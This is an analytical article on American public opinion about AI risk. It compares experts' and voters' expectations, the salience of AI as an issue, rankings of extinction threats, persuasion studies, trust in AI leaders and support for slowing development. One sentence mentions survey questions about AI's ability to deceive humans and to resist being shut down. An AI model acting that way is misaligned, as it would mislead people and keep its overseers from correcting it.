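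Many researchers would attribute the gap to the public's lack of knowledge about AI. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers which misunderstandings of AI research lay behind people's fears, and 74 described at least one. The most common answer, from 13 of them, was that people underestimated how far away human-level AI was. Eleven mentioned the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them, and seven mentioned the influence of fiction.

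The 2018 survey included 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering. If technical knowledge explained why researchers expected HLMI later than the public did, these graduates should have given dates much closer to the researchers'. The table shows the median probabilities.

| HLMI will exist within | No such degree | Computer science or engineering degree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 54% | 50% |
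| 20 years | 70% | 70% |
| 50 years | 88% | 73% |

For the first 20 years, the graduates' forecasts were almost the same as everyone else's, though they were more cautious about the distant future. A technical education apparently doesn't make people think like AI researchers. But an engineering degree may involve no AI at all, and these figures concern when HLMI will arrive rather than whether it will be good. Technical knowledge may affect people's hopes for HLMI more than their forecasts of when it will arrive, since people with technical experience were more supportive of developing it.

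Direct experience of AI could also help explain the gap. When Pew ran its survey, about a third of American adults had used an AI chatbot, compared with nearly all of the experts. But even among people who had used chatbots, 61% of experts and 33% of the public had found them extremely or very helpful. Experts may use chatbots more skilfully or have jobs where chatbots are more useful.

Self-selection is harder to test. People who expect AI to do good are more likely to make a career of it, so AI experts might have been optimists before they studied the subject. Researchers would need to survey students before they chose a field and follow them for years.

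The superforecasters on the LEAP panel offer indirect evidence that a career in AI is not the main source of optimism. They qualified by forecasting accurately rather than by working in AI, and they have no obvious financial stake in it. If careers were the main source, their views should resemble the public's, but they were more optimistic than the experts about AI's impact on the country. They may have selected themselves in other ways, however, since people who enjoy forecasting tournaments are not typical.

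The remaining well-supported explanation is that experts expect to benefit from AI and many other people don't. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts but only 24% of the public thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally. The two groups differed most on jobs and the economy, where gains for some can mean losses for others, and least on elections, where experts have no special advantage. 56% of the public and 25% of experts were seriously concerned about job loss.

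This is not proof, because someone who expects AI to be good for the country will usually expect to share in the benefits. But income seems to matter among the public too, since high earners viewed AI more favourably than other voters in the April 2026 Fox News poll. Pew could see how much of the gap depends on such advantages by comparing its experts with members of the public who have similar incomes and education.

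## How firmly do people hold these expectations, and what do they want done?

Many Americans who think AI is likely to end humanity don't consider it a top political issue. In The Argument's June 2026 poll of registered voters, 27% called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. According to Jain, a quarter of all voters called extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two.

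That leaves about 2% of voters who called extinction likely and also put AI in their top two issues. So roughly 7% of the voters who called extinction likely put AI in their top two (2/27), compared with about 5% of all other voters (4/73). Because of rounding, the 7% could be anything from 4% to 11%. Even at 11%, nearly nine in ten voters who called extinction likely gave priority to two other issues.

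The headline on Jain's article, that these voters "don't care", goes too far. The 6% measures salience, or how important people consider an issue compared with others. Each voter could name only two issues, so someone who is very worried about AI may still put rent and health care first. When Quinnipiac University asked about AI by itself in September 2026, 74% of adults said it was very important for the country to establish guardrails for AI systems. The Argument also finished its interviews three months before the warnings of September 2026, which may have raised AI's salience.

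### Why do so few people make AI a priority?

There are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something that a pollster could check.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| People hold the belief weakly | Many give a different answer the next time | Interview the same people again a few weeks later |
| The danger seems remote | Those who expect extinction soon rank AI higher than those who expect it later | Ask for a date |
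| People feel powerless | Those who think governments can reduce the danger rank AI higher | Ask whether any policy would help |
| The question prompts agreement | Many also agree with the opposite statement | Ask a random half of the sample whether humanity will survive AI |

Two of The Argument's own staff, Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. They pointed out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain also compared the issue to abortion. Polls had shown that ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. The comparison shows that an issue can suddenly matter much more to voters after an event. But nobody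 could vote after human extinction, so a smaller disaster would have to have that effect.

Rethink Priorities found some support for this explanation in April 2023, when it asked Americans how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. It estimated that 72% worried little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and fewer than 10% a lot or more. Worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction within fifty years. This may be because people find it easier to picture losing a job than the end of humanity, but Rethink Priorities noted that the question about harm and good may capture every kind of concern at once. It also had no figures on worry about other issues, so it is hard to say whether 72% is unusual.

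Rethink Priorities also warned that surveys on such an unfamiliar subject can collect "pseudo-opinions", answers people form on the spot when asked. Answers varied widely between two polls from early 2023. Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm, while 46% expected equal amounts. Rethink Priorities used a different description and more answer options, and 48% expected more good while 19% expected equal amounts. The share expecting more harm differed much less, at 41% in Monmouth's poll and 31% in Rethink Priorities' poll. People's optimism about AI was therefore probably less firmly held than their pessimism, though neither poll tested how firmly they expected extinction.

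A survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025 gives some support to the idea that people feel powerless. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should never exist or should wait until developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. Yet 67% expected someone to develop it, so at least 31% held both views (64 + 67 − 100). Some of them may have expected developers to make it safe first, but the most common expectation was development with minimal safeguards.

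Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, expressed the same resignation to the Associated Press. After mentioning the film *Terminator*, he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Voters often care about problems they can't control themselves, such as inflation, but they usually think politicians can do something about them. Someone who sees AI as unstoppable has less reason to make it a political priority, even if it frightens them.

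### Which threats do people consider most likely to end humanity?

People rank AI low when they have to compare it with other threats. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction and estimated that 42% of Americans would choose nuclear war and 4% AI. AI came last of the five specific threats, which also included climate change, asteroid impacts and pandemics.

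In August 2025, YouGov gave 1,128 adult citizens a list that named eleven causes and let them choose up to three. "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth with 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%), and just ahead of an extreme volcano or tsunami (15%).

It would be easy to conclude that four times as many people now see AI as the main threat, but the extra choices alone could have produced the increase. Someone who ranks nuclear war first, climate change second and AI third counts towards the 16%, but wouldn't have counted towards the 4%. YouGov's respondents who gave an answer chose an average of about 2.3 causes each. The shares for the other threats also suggest that the format matters:

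| Cause | One choice, April 2023 (%) | Up to three choices, August 2025 (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 42 | 55 | 1.3 |
| Pandemic | 8 | 26 | 3.3 |
| AI | 4 | 16 | 4.0 |

The share for pandemics also more than tripled, although there is no obvious reason for people to have become so much more afraid of them between 2023 and 2025. Letting people choose more threats raises the share for a threat that many rank second or third more than for one they already rank first. Some of AI's increase may still be real, but measuring it would require two polls in the same format.

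The share of people who choose a threat also depends on the other options. In the 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but Rethink Priorities found a gap in the same direction in 2023, with 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats. This doesn't mean that Republicans fear AI more. In 2025, 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so fewer Democrats were left to choose anything else.

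YouGov found that 21% of people under 30 chose AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 or over. This 10-point difference is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 8 points.

These rankings help to explain the low salience of AI. Two months after the August poll, 53% of YouGov's respondents called it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. If the two samples held the same views, at least 37% of adults considered this likely but did not count AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. They may think three other threats are even more likely. But the difference could also arise because people tend to agree when a question names only AI, whereas when they see a list, they think of threats they take more seriously.

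### Can arguments change people's minds?

One sign of a weakly held belief is that it changes easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested this on an audience at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

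Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from about 50% to 70% using the midpoints. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and it is a better measure here because it doesn't jump from one range to the next. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 people chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

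The effect was largest among people who knew least about the subject:

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Higher estimate (%) | Same (%) | Lower (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 40 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 52 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 75 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 80 | 20 | −4 |

We would expect this pattern if newcomers hold their estimates less firmly than people who have studied the subject. The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' estimates didn't rise more just because they started lower. But the expert row is weak evidence, because only two of the ten experts changed their answer.

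The event also made people more confident in their estimates, raising average confidence from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The largest increase was among people who had heard only a little about the subject. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

The audience was very unlike the general public. Everyone there, including the newcomers, had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate before the talk was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk didn't convince them, the average increase is too high. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk, even though the survey was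 anonymous. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study.

No comparison group heard a different talk, and no later survey checked whether the effect lasted. A stronger test would randomly assign ordinary adults to read an argument that the danger is real, an argument against it, or something unrelated, and then question them again a month later.

Shorter messages have had less effect on views about policy. In spring 2023, YouGov asked three versions of a question about pausing some AI development, and support ranged only from 58% to 61%. It was 60% in a version that included a short statement of the opposing view. Rethink Priorities found lower support, 51%, when it mentioned that only "some" technology leaders had called for a pause and gave other leaders' objections. The difference could come from the wording or the sample. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in both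 surveys, so people do not seem to have invented this preference for the pollster.

People who score higher on a test of AI knowledge are also more worried about AI, but this is weak evidence that learning about AI makes people more worried. Bryson Gillette grouped respondents by how many of 16 questions about AI's current abilities they answered correctly. Of the top scorers, 79% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. But the questions covered AI's ability to deceive humans and to resist being shut down. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous would be more likely to get those right, even without knowing the answers.

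### Do people believe the AI leaders' warnings?

People may also find an argument less persuasive if they suspect the speaker's motives. In Public First's September 2026 poll for Politico, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, according to The Express Tribune. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

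Respondents were asked whether AI leaders believe their own warnings, and people can think someone is sincere but wrong. Their answers therefore don't establish Landymore's conclusion that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". About a quarter of respondents also chose neither explanation. The two explanations are compatible, because an executive could fear AI and still notice that talking about its power attracts investors.

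People can also believe the warnings are sincere without trusting those who give them. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University found that 45% of Americans did not trust the leaders of AI companies at all and another 29% did not trust them much. If about half of Americans think the warnings are sincere, as in the Politico poll, then at least roughly a quarter must think so while distrusting the leaders. Holding both views is reasonable, because someone who keeps building a technology he thinks could kill everyone may be honest about the danger and still seem a poor choice to manage it.

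### Do people want AI development to slow down or stop?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but far fewer want it to stop. In a Public First poll that offered two positions, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits, according to The Express Tribune. In a Quinnipiac University poll that offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

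Many people who chose a pause in the Politico poll would probably have preferred a slowdown if Public First had offered one. CBS News similarly summarized its own September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development "but not stop it".

The Future of Life Institute's survey found more support for a pause, with just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate one until developers prove that AI is safe. But respondents rated each approach separately instead of choosing between them. Nearly three-quarters of all respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have supported both. The two policies conflict if taken literally, so many people were probably expressing a general wish for caution. The 30% who thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI took a clearer position.

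Respondents to that survey had also read a description of superhuman AI before they gave their views on policy. The description, as Bryson Gillette reproduces it, mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and added that many researchers think superhuman AI could arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI. Reading this may have made respondents more likely to support a pause. The sponsor campaigns on the issue, so its figures deserve more caution than those of pollsters with no position.

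The same applies to a June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative they saw. But Quinnipiac University, which doesn't campaign on AI, found that 86% of adults supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

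### Did the warnings create this preference?

Most American voters already wanted slower AI development in 2023. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters that July, 72% preferred to slow it down and 8% to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 77% said companies should slow down or stop. The two questions differ too much for the 5-point gap to show a change in opinion. Support for a pause was, if anything, lower in Public First's September poll than in the spring 2023 polls, possibly because the alternative Public First offered was to continue for the sake of the benefits.

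Polls on how fast AI is developing also show no clear effect of the warnings. In a September 2026 AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said that AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a Pew Research Center poll that February, 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). Both polls used probability samples. Pew's respondents could also say that they were not sure, and 16% did. Without them, the share answering "too quickly" would be 75%, which makes an increase since February look even less likely.

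But the parties may have moved apart. In YouGov's poll in late May and early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Differences in the pollsters' methods could easily explain a few points, but probably not the difference between a 5-point gap and a 22-point one. Trump voters are also divided over a pause. In the Politico poll, according to Landymore, 44% of them supported one and 40% wanted development to continue, compared with 58% and 28% of Harris voters.

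### Does competition with China change people's minds?

Trump's main argument against a slowdown is that China would gain an advantage, but most Americans seem unpersuaded. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 81% put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation, and 14% did the reverse (International Business Times, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, 2026).

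These large majorities partly reflect the appeal of the words "careful" and "safety." But in the AP-NORC poll, people rated each goal separately, and the goals ranked in the same order. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Associated Press.

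People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up, and few voters have had to choose between that and other things they want. Even those who would make it a priority may not know which party to vote for. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% put more trust in the Democrats and 21% in the Republicans. According to the Associated Press, only about half of each party's supporters thought their side would handle AI better.
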